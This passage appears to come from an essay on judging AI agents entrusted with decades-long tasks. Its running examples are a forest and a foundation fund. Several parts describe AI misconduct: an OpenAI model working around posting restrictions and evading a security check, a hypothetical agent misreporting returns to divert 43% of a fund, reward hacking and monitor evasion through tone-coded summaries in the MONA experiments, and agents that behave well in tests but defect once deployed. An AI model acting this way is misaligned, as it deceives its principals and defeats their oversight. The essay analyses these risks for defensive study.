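Suppose the hillside covers 100 hectares, and its timber will bring in $1 million in year 40 if the strategy is sound and nothing if it isn't. In year 20, the owner has doubts and could sell the young stand for $20,000. At a discount rate of 3%, the $1 million harvest is worth about $554,000 in year 20. If *q* is the chance that the strategy is sound, continuing is worth *q* × $554,000. With no running costs, continuing is therefore worth more than selling unless *q* is below 3.6%.

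An owner who continues on these grounds isn't making the mistake of holding on because of money already spent, since the calculation leaves out everything the owner paid in the first 20 years. A more patient owner has less reason to stop. At a discount rate of 7%, the owner should stop if *q* is below 7.7%, but at 1% only if it is below 2.4%.

Running costs can change the answer a lot. At a 3% discount rate, paying one dollar a year for the remaining 20 years costs the owner $14.88, valued at year 20.

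| Yearly cost of continuing | Continue only if the chance of soundness is at least |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| $5,000 | 17% |
| $10,000 | 30% |
| $20,000 | 57% |

These thresholds assume that an owner who continues will pay the costs until the harvest. If the owner can stop later after learning more, continuing makes sense even when the chances are somewhat below these thresholds.

The option of starting again, by contrast, raises the threshold for continuing. Suppose the owner can replant the hillside for $100,000, either now or after the harvest in year 40, using a strategy that is certain to be sound. Replanting now is worth about $207,000 after costs, while the chance to replant in year 40 is worth $114,000 in year-20 terms. With no running costs, the threshold then rises from 3.6% to about 20%. The case for continuing is therefore strongest when the owner has no good alternative use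 for the land.

A rational principal may thus keep an agent it strongly doubts. If there are no running costs, an owner who is 90% sure that the strategy has failed still expects about $55,000 from continuing, compared with $20,000 from selling, even though nine out of ten owners in this position would end up with nothing. Better monitoring might raise an owner's doubt from 50% to 90% without changing the decision. An owner may therefore reasonably wait a long time between first suspecting a fault and acting on it, and the fault can keep doing damage throughout.

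The owner might instead keep the trees and dismiss the agent, provided somebody else can take over. This is often the better choice if the main worry is what the agent will do next rather than what it has already planted.

### Losing the skill to take over

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand an agent, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button is of little help to someone who can't tell when to press it. They also point out that an agent that usually works well can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

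Delegation may gradually take away the knowledge that the owner needs for this. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who faces many similar tasks and does some of them alone while delegating the rest to an AI system. The person's skill, θ, and the share of tasks delegated, *p*, both lie between 0 and 1, and they change as follows:

θ′ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

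*p*′ = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, practice improves the person's skill and delegation erodes it, at a speed set by Δ. In the second, *a* is the AI system's skill, and the penalty for poor work is the square of its distance from perfection. The person delegates more when the system does better work than they do and less when it does worse, at a rate set by κ.

If the share of delegated tasks, *p*, stays fixed, skill settles at a single level, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*). With Δ at 2, someone who delegates half of their work ends up with a skill of 0.33. If the share can change, there are two stable outcomes. The person either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses the skill altogether.

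The outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose the person and the system both have a skill of 0.5 and Δ is again 2. The tipping point is then a delegation share of one third. Someone who starts by delegating 30% of tasks will eventually become fully skilled, while someone who starts at 40% will lose the skill.

A better AI system makes losing the skill more likely. If the system's skill is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the tipping point for the same person is 11% or lower, so the person who started at 30% now loses the skill too. A better system can also make delegating appear helpful for longer. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the system will eventually perform worse than they would have without AI. Until then, they may well perform better with it, so performance alone gives little warning.

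That proof depends on the strong assumption that a person who works alone eventually approaches perfect skill, and so overtakes any imperfect system. Many people never get that far, and they might do better by delegating permanently. The model also represents skill as a single number and is based on people receiving accurate feedback on their work. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative, not fitted to data. They still find two stable outcomes in several variations, including one in which people learn something by studying the system's work. In that variation, the worse outcome leaves people with some skill instead of none.

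The forest owner would have to decide whether to delegate more using only interim measures. In one variation of the model, people overestimate the AI system's skill, which makes them more likely to become dependent on it. Gaming those measures could have this effect if good-looking reports persuaded the owner to let the last forester go. An owner who later wanted to dismiss the agent would first have to find someone who could judge the stand, so both the decision and the repair would take longer.

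### A fault that OpenAI corrected

Late discovery doesn't always make correction slow or difficult. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company's earlier evaluations had missed the problems, which appeared when staff began using the model on a limited scale under monitoring.

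In one test, the model was told to share its results only on OpenAI's internal chat. The rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission, so the model spent an hour working around its restrictions and posted the results publicly. In another case, it evaded a security check through a series of steps. OpenAI notes that each step in such a series can look acceptable on its own, even when a person would never have approved the outcome.

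OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the entire sequence of actions instead of checking each one separately. If the sequence looks like an attempt to get around a limit, the monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.

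To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before running. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. These results are OpenAI's own assessment, and it did not give a detection rate.

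This is good evidence that people can correct faults that pre-release tests miss, provided that they start with limited use, watch it closely and are able to pause. But the correction did not undo everything. Although OpenAI quickly withdrew the public submission, other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cite it. The technique that spread was useful, but OpenAI would have found it just as hard to take back something harmful.

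The correction also covered only the places where OpenAI was looking. When it published its account, the company had not yet noticed the Medicare breach, which was already a month old. The government waited 83 days to be told about that breach. OpenAI has since begun to monitor models in real time during training as well. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that this allowed the company to tell the state government of New South Wales about a later incident within 48 hours.

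Both cases involved delays of days or months, and the agents' conduct alone showed that something was wrong. But an agent that thins a forest badly may not break any rules or set off any alarms. OpenAI could also test its remedy by recreating earlier situations, but a forest owner who gives the agent new thinning rules in year 20 may have to wait until the harvest to learn whether they were any better.

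## Who receives the gains from patience

A strategy can have every fault described so far and still make money. The owner of a badly thinned forest may sell the timber for several times what the planting cost and be pleased. The argument's conclusion is about the part of the patience premium that this owner does not receive, which serves ends the owner did not choose.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million that it won't need for 30 years (the figures are invented). In short-term bonds earning 3% a year, the money would grow to $243 million. A patient strategy of buying young woodland and shares in small research companies could earn 7% a year and produce $761 million. The difference, $518 million, is the patience premium. To calculate it, the foundation needs to know both returns, but it can look up only the bond return.

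### What an agent can gain

Most AI agents have no money of their own, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for one to receive part of this premium. There are at least three possibilities.

The agent could earn an agency rent, which is payment beyond the least it would have accepted for the work. It could also control resources that the principal lets it use at its discretion, such as a cash reserve or spare computing time. The principal still owns these resources and loses nothing until the agent uses them for something else. Finally, the agent could steer the results towards its own objective. When the forest agent pursues standing volume instead of value, nobody receives a payment, and the agent's gain is the trees that the owner would have cut.

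The gain can also go to the company that develops or operates the agent. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to design, deploy and monetise AI agents. A supplier might charge the foundation far more than the service costs to provide, or set up the agent to buy from the supplier's business partners. Neither possibility depends on assumptions about the agent's own goals.

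Paying an AI agent directly may give it little incentive at present. Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that a reward is an incentive only if the agent's decisions depend on it. In 240 runs with two language models, describing incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success. Allocating models and computing effort to suit each task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The simplest explanation is that the extra resources made the agents more capable, which could happen even if the agents didn't want them.

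### Losing 43% without noticing

The foundation does not know that 7% is attainable. Its advisers say that such investments normally return 5%, which would produce $432 million after 30 years. An agent that earns 7% and reports 5% can therefore divert $329 million, or 43% of the final value, and leave the foundation content. The diverted money is 63% of the patience premium, but the foundation still appears to have earned $189 million more than it would have with bonds.

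The agent takes only a small share of the fund each year. In the first year the fund earns $7 million and the agent takes $2 million. To hold the foundation's return at 5%, the agent takes about 1.9% of the fund each year, slightly less than the 2% annual fee in Foster and Young's hedge-fund example. Over 30 years it takes $133 million, and it earns the other $196 million if it invests that money at 7%. An agent that spent the money immediately each year would cost the foundation just as much but gain only the $133 million.

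If the attainable return is *a*, the return that the principal considers normal is *n*, and the delegation lasts *t* years, the diverted share of the final value is

1 − ((1 + *n*)/(1 + *a*))^*t*

| Years | Value at 7% ($ million) | Value at 5% ($ million) | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 105 | 2% |
| 10 | 197 | 163 | 17% |
| 20 | 387 | 265 | 31% |
| 30 | 761 | 432 | 43% |
| 40 | 1,497 | 704 | 53% |

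The loss is large because the share grows through compounding, which would happen even if the foundation hired a new agent every year and each one took 1.9%. The payoff delay only makes the loss harder to discover, because young woodland has no daily market price to compare with the agent's reports.

### Whether the diversion would leave a trace

The example depends on two conditions. The foundation must not know the attainable return, and the diversion must leave no other evidence.

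The second condition is hard to meet with money. If $2 million leaves the fund, somebody receives it, and an auditor with statements directly from the bank could find the payment without knowing what the fund should have earned. An auditor can also count the cash and computing time that the agent may use at its discretion.

Steered results are much harder to find this way. Suppose the agent buys the wrong woodland because it favours standing volume. Every purchase has a genuine invoice, the accounts balance, and the fund grows by 5% a year. The foundation has lost the extra $329 million that a 7% return would have produced, but nobody else received it, because the fund never earned it. An incompetent agent would leave the same record, so even a foundation that discovered the shortfall might be unable to tell whether its agent had steered the results or was incompetent.

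So the diversion that is easiest to hide may also give the agent the least to spend. The most plausible large, hidden transfer is probably one in which a supplier's agent regularly pays a business partner slightly too much. The partner receives the money, the invoices are genuine, and only someone who knows the market price would object.

The first condition can hold even when the foundation suspects that 7% is possible. Suppose the fund's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average over *t* years then has a standard error of 10/√*t* points. The foundation would need 100 years of returns for the missing two points to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

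### Comparing rival agents

The foundation could learn much faster by dividing its money between several agents. The agents would face the same markets and weather, so much of the random variation would cancel out when the foundation compared their returns. If the difference between two agents' returns varies by 3 points a year instead of 10, a 2-point gap reaches the same threshold after 9 years.

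The rival agent would help even if it also diverted some of the return. If it diverts only one percentage point a year, the foundation sees a return of 6% and can demand the same from every agent. The fund would then reach $574 million, and the diverted share would fall from 43% to 25%. A third agent could undercut the second, and with enough competition, agents might be able to divert very little.

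But a comparison can reveal only what differs between the agents. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of steering its investments towards standing volume. If the foundation hires five agents with independent objectives, the chance that all five do so is about 3%. If all five run on the same model, it could be close to 50%. If all five did so, the foundation would see five funds growing by 5% a year and take this to confirm that 5% is normal. This could happen without the agents communicating, since similar training could give them the same bias.

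Agents could also coordinate deliberately, though, as in a cartel, each would have an incentive to win business by offering a better deal. Copies of one model might keep coordinating more easily, because each could predict what the others would do.

A comparison is also only as good as the measure it uses. Until the harvest, an owner with two hillsides can compare them only on interim measures such as tree height.

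### The dispute over agency rents

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how AI systems could gain influence by being useful. Training tries out huge numbers of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, because performing well is a way to gain influence. Favouring systems that seem honest wouldn't solve this, because an influence-seeking system would then do best by seeming honest. At first it would provide valuable services and sensible-looking advice, and people really would get richer.

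Christiano, an AI safety researcher, says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. He says one reason for hope is that developers improve systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. In the foundation's case, an influence-seeking agent would deliver the expected $432 million and use the rest to make itself harder to replace.

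The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear does not fit what economists have learned about agency. He finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the work, so an agent that does twice as much would produce about twice the gain and twice the loss. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and typically still find that agents' rents are modest. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old who hires people to manage a fortune. He argues that it is far from obvious that the child does worse when the available managers become more capable, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to show why.

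Hanson also lists factors that do make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and actions, noisy outcomes, impatience, uniqueness, and easy coordination among agents. By these criteria, a 30-year mandate for an AI agent looks harder to manage than most delegation because outcomes are noisy and information is hidden, but easier if the agent is patient. Using copies of the same model helps because they can easily replace one another, but they may also coordinate easily.

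In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute, and Christiano told them he did not expect extremely high agency rents. He expected people to become richer in absolute terms unless there was a conflict, while AI systems gained a growing share of wealth and influence. Ordinary rents would be enough for that. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the economic literature is consistent with AI agents earning some rents but does not address how the agents might later use them.

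They also doubted that the literature could rule out severe losses. Despite an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which is unrealistic when people delegate because the agent knows more. The results also depend heavily on each model's assumptions, and most models assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Hanson answered that critics could make the same complaint about any theory, and that the models with a less rational principal do not show far larger rents.

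The foundation example suggests that modest rents can lead to a large shift in wealth. The agent takes 1.9% of the fund each year, about the size of an ordinary management fee, and its take stays in proportion to the fund, much as Hanson would expect. Yet after 37 years the agent would hold more than the foundation, but only if it keeps and reinvests almost everything it takes. If the rent goes to a supplier that spends it on salaries and dividends, the agent gains no such influence.

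### Would training on short runs produce a patient agent?

Rohin Shah, who heads advanced AI safety work at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to doubt that an agent would accumulate wealth for decades. Speaking for himself rather than Google in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said developers would run reinforcement learning over stretches of perhaps "a week or a month at most", not a year. By default, he expects a model trained this way to learn to get a high score by the end of such a stretch, cheating where it can. Trying to take over the world would require much longer-term goals.

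This is a good reason to doubt that an agent would secretly build up a fortune over 30 years. It is a weaker objection to steered results, which don't require a long-term goal. If an agent slightly favored standing volume in every week-long run, the forest would have too many trees after about 2,000 runs. The foundation's agent could also take its $2 million a year without planning past the end of the year.

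The long horizon may also come from the principal. The foundation tells its agent to maximise the value of the fund in 30 years, and a capable model might plan that far ahead even if its training runs lasted only a week. If that objective were slightly wrong, the agent would pursue it with the same patience.

Shah knows of no argument that rules out deceptive habits learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones, but he doesn't think people should expect this by default. His prediction might also change if training runs became much longer. OpenAI wrote in July that its models may act on their own for days or even weeks, but this describes how people use the models, not how long the training runs are.

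Even if Shah is right, the foundation could lose part of the patience premium without anyone else gaining it. A model that had learned to seek short-term reward might fell the trees early, or sell the fund's slow investments to make this year's report look better.

### How patient language models appear to be

Several research teams have tried to measure how language models weigh sooner rewards against later ones. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. The usual scoring assumes that a person values a sum *A*, due in *D* days, at *A*/(1 + *kD*) today, so a lower *k* means more patience. The *k* for people was about 0.013, and the models' was below 0.005, three to eight times lower. At a *k* of 0.013, $100 due in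 100 days is worth about $43 today, and at 0.003 it is worth about $77.

An agent several times more patient than people on this questionnaire would still not be patient enough for the foundation. Taken literally, a *k* of 0.003 makes $761 million in 30 years worth only about $22 million today, so an agent with that *k* would turn down the 7% investment. But people with even higher values of *k* save for retirement, which suggests that answers about delays of a few months are a poor guide to decisions over decades.

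The measured preferences were also unstable. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the models reason step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) became less patient, while one with 8 billion became more patient. They could also raise the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold by directly altering the smaller model's internal activity. A supplier with access to a model's internals might therefore be able to change how patient the model appears without the customer knowing.

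They then tested whether a model's choices made sense when there was a deadline. The model could choose $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. In the crucial cases the deadline was between one and five years away, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Their main model, the small open Qwen3-4B, chose the larger sum about half the time. Its answer depended on the order of the options and almost not at all on the size of the reward. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models chose the feasible option at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed for longer deadlines.

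A person who values time consistently is more likely to wait when the reward for waiting is larger or the delay is shorter. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. Describing such a model with a single discount rate may therefore be misleading.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, asked 12 models to choose between small payments a few weeks apart. They added a one-line instruction to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini changed their choices substantially in the instructed direction. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers were so scattered that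 Mazyaki and colleagues compare the model to a random number generator. These are older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Even a consistent answer to a questionnaire would be weak evidence about how an agent will behave. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economists' distinction between stated preferences, the principles a model expresses when asked in general terms, and revealed preferences, the pattern of its choices in specific situations. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 24 models and found that the match depended heavily on how the questions were asked. The match improved considerably when models could say they had no preference while stating their values, but the correlation fell to near zero or below when they could also decline to choose in the specific situations. Even the "revealed" preferences in a questionnaire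 are choices in imaginary situations, since a model that chooses $20,000 receives no money.

How much an agent values the future may depend less on its underlying model than on the software around it. In Su's mathematical model, the agent's discount factor depends on how well it keeps its memory and identity, and replacing the agent reduces the factor to zero. Designers who want an agent to respond to deferred rewards would therefore have a reason to give it a lasting memory and identity, and some control over resources it could use later. An agent would need the same things to accumulate a premium for itself.

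### Has it happened?

None of these experiments showed an AI agent capturing a patience premium. The models answered questionnaires or did short tasks, and Su tested longer tasks only in a simulation. Although no case could have lasted 30 years yet, one lasting a year or two could exist. It would be difficult to prove. An investigator would have to establish what the strategy could have earned, where the difference went, and whether it went there because of the agent's objective or because the agent invested poorly.

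The argument implies that principals will seldom have this evidence, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Cases would be easiest to find where a principal had divided similar assets between agents built on different models, because one agent's results would help show what another could have earned.

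## Ways to judge and steer an agent before the outcome is known

A principal who has no rival agents to compare, or whose rival agents all share the same fault, can still judge and steer an agent before the outcome is known. Some remedies provide evidence about the final result earlier, which counters premise 1. Others make interim measures harder to game (premise 2), expose an altered objective (premise 3) or limit the damage from a late discovery (premise 4). All of them must work without the final result, so they need a substitute for it, usually somebody's forecast.

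### Rewarding the plan instead of the result

Suppose an AI agent managing a forest chooses the plots where a surveyor will measure the trees, and five years later is rewarded for the average height of those trees. Choosing the plots with the best soil earns no reward at the time, but it raises the average measured in year 5. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, because the trick works only if the agent takes more than one step.

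Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such tricks because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. If *r*ᵢ is the reward at step *i*, training favours actions that raise

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") keeps only the immediate reward, *r*ᵢ, and adds an approval score, *a*ᵢ, then trains the agent to maximise *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ. The approval score is an overseer's immediate estimate of how much the action improves the long-term prospects. The discount factor is in effect zero, so any foresight that the training rewards comes from the overseer.

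In the forest example, a forester would score the agent's choice of plots by how useful the survey is likely to be. Even if she did not notice that some plots had unusually good soil, the agent would have no incentive to favour them, because the reward in year 5 no longer counts towards the earlier choice. MONA can therefore work even when the overseer would not recognise the trick. A deferred bonus takes the opposite approach, since it is meant to give the agent an incentive to improve the harvest.

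Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on a separate set of good tests.

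In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely penalised these summaries. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

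The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera to collect its reward twice. The agent trained with MONA did not block the camera, but agents became more likely to do so as training counted rewards from further ahead. Even when the researchers made the approval scores quite inaccurate, they could find a training horizon at which the agent did its job without cheating.

These are small demonstrations, and the two with language models had only two steps each. They also showed that the benefit is easily lost. In the loan task, when the researchers scored each summary by the result a fixed copy of the model achieved with it, instead of by the overseer's judgment, the hidden nationality reappeared in the summaries. To keep the benefit, the overseer has to approve a plan because it looks good in advance, without first seeing how it turns out.

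MONA also does nothing to prevent a bad action that looks good on its own, because an agent still gains by impressing the overseer. Ordering the wrong seedlings, for example, is a single step with 40 years of consequences. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough to evaluate accurately, but this is hard to do for a step like planting a tree.

The main drawback is that the agent cannot benefit from plans the overseer does not understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could hardly have produced the move, because nobody would have approved it beforehand. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would increase monitoring first.

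### Predicting the harvest from the first few years

The forester's approval is only as reliable as her forecast, which old records can improve. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show how to estimate a final outcome from several early ones by combining two data sets. The first comes from an experiment too recent to have a final outcome, but it shows how a treatment changed the early outcomes. The second covers older cases with both early and final outcomes. The researcher uses the older cases to predict the final outcome from each combination of early outcomes. This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates it for everyone in the new experiment and compares the treated and untreated groups.

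Suppose that in old stands each extra metre of height at age seven goes with $400 more timber per hectare at harvest, and each extra percentage point of survival with $50 more (invented figures again). If a new planting method adds half a metre and four percentage points, then 33 years before the harvest the index predicts a gain of $400 per hectare, $200 for height and $200 for survival.

The comparison between treated and untreated cases has to be fair, as it is when the researcher assigns treatment at random. The method also requires comparability, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes as the old and new data sharing the same relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes. The key assumption is surrogacy. Once the researcher knows the early outcomes, knowing who received the treatment must add nothing to the prediction:

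P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*)

Here *Y* is the final result, *S* the early outcomes, *W* the treatment and *X* whatever the researcher knew beforehand. In other words, the whole effect of the planting method on the timber must show in the height and survival of the seven-year-old trees. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers cannot test these assumptions with the two data sets and would need late results from the experiment itself.

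The researchers had long-term results from a randomised experiment on a California programme to help welfare recipients find work, described in a World Bank blog post. The data covered 36 quarters in four places. They set aside the late results from Riverside and predicted them from its early ones, using the relationship they found in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. With six quarters of employment data, their estimate came close to the programme's effect on employment over the full nine years. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of an estimate from the actual late results, which would need a sample about 2.4 times as large to be as precise. The estimate from early data is more precise because it leaves out the luck that affects people's later careers.

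The early data in that test covered a sixth of the full period. For a 40-year forest, that would be less than seven years, but young trees may be less informative about timber than early jobs are about later ones. The three other places in the test had also run the same programme. The forest owner would need the equivalent, records from old stands managed by a similar agent, and none exist.

Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem because they test thousands of changes a year and care about effects that appear much later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. Some of the evidence comes from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which analysed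 randomised experiments at Netflix. According to Sigerson and colleagues, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of the experiments.

Early measures sometimes mislead, though. Facebook once gave content quality less weight in choosing what to show a random group of users, mostly by no longer marking down clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Averages can also mislead. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal customers use a service much more and those close to leaving use it slightly less. Average use rises, but more customers leave.

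### When the agent aims at the index

Reversals may be rare among changes that people make for other reasons, but an agent rewarded for raising the index has a reason to find them. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who learns from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement then gets many clicks but no sales. Surrogacy fails because, even among people who clicked, which advertisement they saw strongly predicts whether they will buy. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a team that knows engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days.

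In the forest example, the index adds $400 for each extra metre of height, however the agent achieved it. If crowding the seedlings adds a metre but doesn't increase the harvest, the prediction is $400 too high, and an agent looking for the easiest way to add height is likely to find this one. Athey and colleagues recommend combining several early outcomes, which helps if they are hard to fake at the same time. Crowded trees are usually slender, so adding stem thickness to the index would expose this trick, but perhaps not others.

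An index can remain useful even when a policy is chosen to raise it. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) chose a targeting policy by its effect on a surrogate index and later checked it against 18 months of revenue. With more than a month of early data, the predicted effects were indistinguishable from the real ones. Policies chosen by early revenue alone did not detectably beat the existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison with a policy based on the true outcome had little statistical power. A targeting policy also has fewer ways to raise an index than an agent that manages a budget and a hillside for 40 years.

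Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change keeps acting after the early measurements end, which violates the standard surrogacy assumption. This problem applies to any long mandate. Tree height in year 7 cannot reflect a thinning that the agent will skip in year 20. The index can therefore help the owner judge the planting, but not the agent's next 33 years of management.

Statisticians are relaxing some of the other assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), for instance, deals with unobserved factors that distort the relationship between early and late outcomes. But the workshop's experts concluded that nothing replaces well-run long-term experiments, because nobody can check whether an index works without at least a few.

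### Checking forecasts that nobody can score yet

An owner without suitable records might ask a language model for a forecast, or rely on the agent's own. Nobody can score a forecast about year 40 until then, but the owner can check whether the forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a set of tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

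Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. At least one of these numbers must be too high, whoever wins. If the forecaster would buy bets at those prices, a trader could sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. They measure inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee this way.

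One of their ten checks concerns conditional probabilities. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a severe drought by year 20 at 50%, and the chance that the stand survives such a drought at 40%. It should then put the chance that the drought happens and the stand survives it at 20%. If it gives 35% instead, the owner can tell that at least one of the three numbers is wrong without waiting 20 years for the outcome.

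Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, using questions whose answers were known by August 2024. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Across the models they tested, inconsistency on the conditional check correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites, and at 0.71 on questions based on news articles. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was a much weaker guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively.

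All ten checks together gave 0.62 and 0.49 on the profit measure, only a little better than the 0.55 and 0.38 from the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam. Part of the connection may therefore be that better models do better at everything. The models are also old, and the questions took months to settle instead of decades. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028, which will eventually allow a longer test.

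Coherence does not prove accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks but gives no information about the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies before answering. It became more consistent on the checks it had corrected for, but not reliably more consistent on the others or more accurate. They warn that a model trained to be consistent could game the measure. An owner can use these checks to reject a forecaster whose forecasts contradict each other, but passing them is little evidence that its forecast of the trees' survival is accurate.

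### Running the forest in a simulator

In a simulator, the owner can run the agent through 40 years in an afternoon. This is most useful for finding faults that rarely cause visible harm in a real forest. An agent that neglects the firebreaks may well reach the real harvest without a fire, but if the risk of fire is 1% a year, the stand would burn in about 33 of 100 simulated 40-year rotations.

Simulation can also reveal a changed objective that would otherwise stay hidden until the harvest. The owner could copy the agent in year 12, with its notes and newly installed model, and run the copy through a simulation of the remaining 28 years, which would be impossible with a human forester.

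The results depend on how well the simulator matches the world. More runs reduce the effect of luck but repeat every error in the simulator. Suppose two species look equally promising beforehand, and there is a 20% chance that the simulator models drought wrongly in a way that reverses their ranking. After a million runs that all rank the first species higher, the owner should still be only 80% sure that it is better. This kind of error is likely to grow with the payoff delay, because simulating a 40-year strategy requires assumptions about the climate and the market decades ahead.

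An agent trained in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that this training gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

The agent may also realise that it is in a simulation, since language models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated, as Tomašev and colleagues noted. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) show that if a misaligned agent knows which tasks are tests, it can behave well in all of them and pursue its own goals once deployed, so the tests don't reveal the misalignment. They propose making the tests and the real task look the same and erasing the agent's memory between them.

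In their model, a misaligned agent gains *R* if it takes the bad action after deployment, loses 1 if it takes the good one, and gets nothing if the principal never deploys it. Since it can't tell the tasks apart, it takes the good action with the same probability, *g*, in all of them. If the principal deploys only agents that pass all *N* tests, a misaligned agent can expect

*g*^*N* × [(1 − *g*)*R* − *g*]

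The first factor is the agent's chance of being deployed, and the second is what deployment is worth to it. The agent's best choice is *g* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). When *R* is 1, it passes a single test 25% of the time and five tests only 1.3% of the time. When *R* is 9, it has more to gain from deployment, so it behaves better and passes five tests 24% of the time. But it then takes the good action 75% of the time once deployed, so the uncertainty improves its behaviour even when it passes the tests.

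These results assume that the agent calculates its interests exactly and that the tests look real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove that enough tests can still screen out misaligned agents that notice imperfect clues that they are being tested. For an agent managing a forest, however, a simulation would have to include decades of believable invoices, weather reports and news, and an agent with internet access could detect the test by looking up the date.

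### Releasing the land in stages

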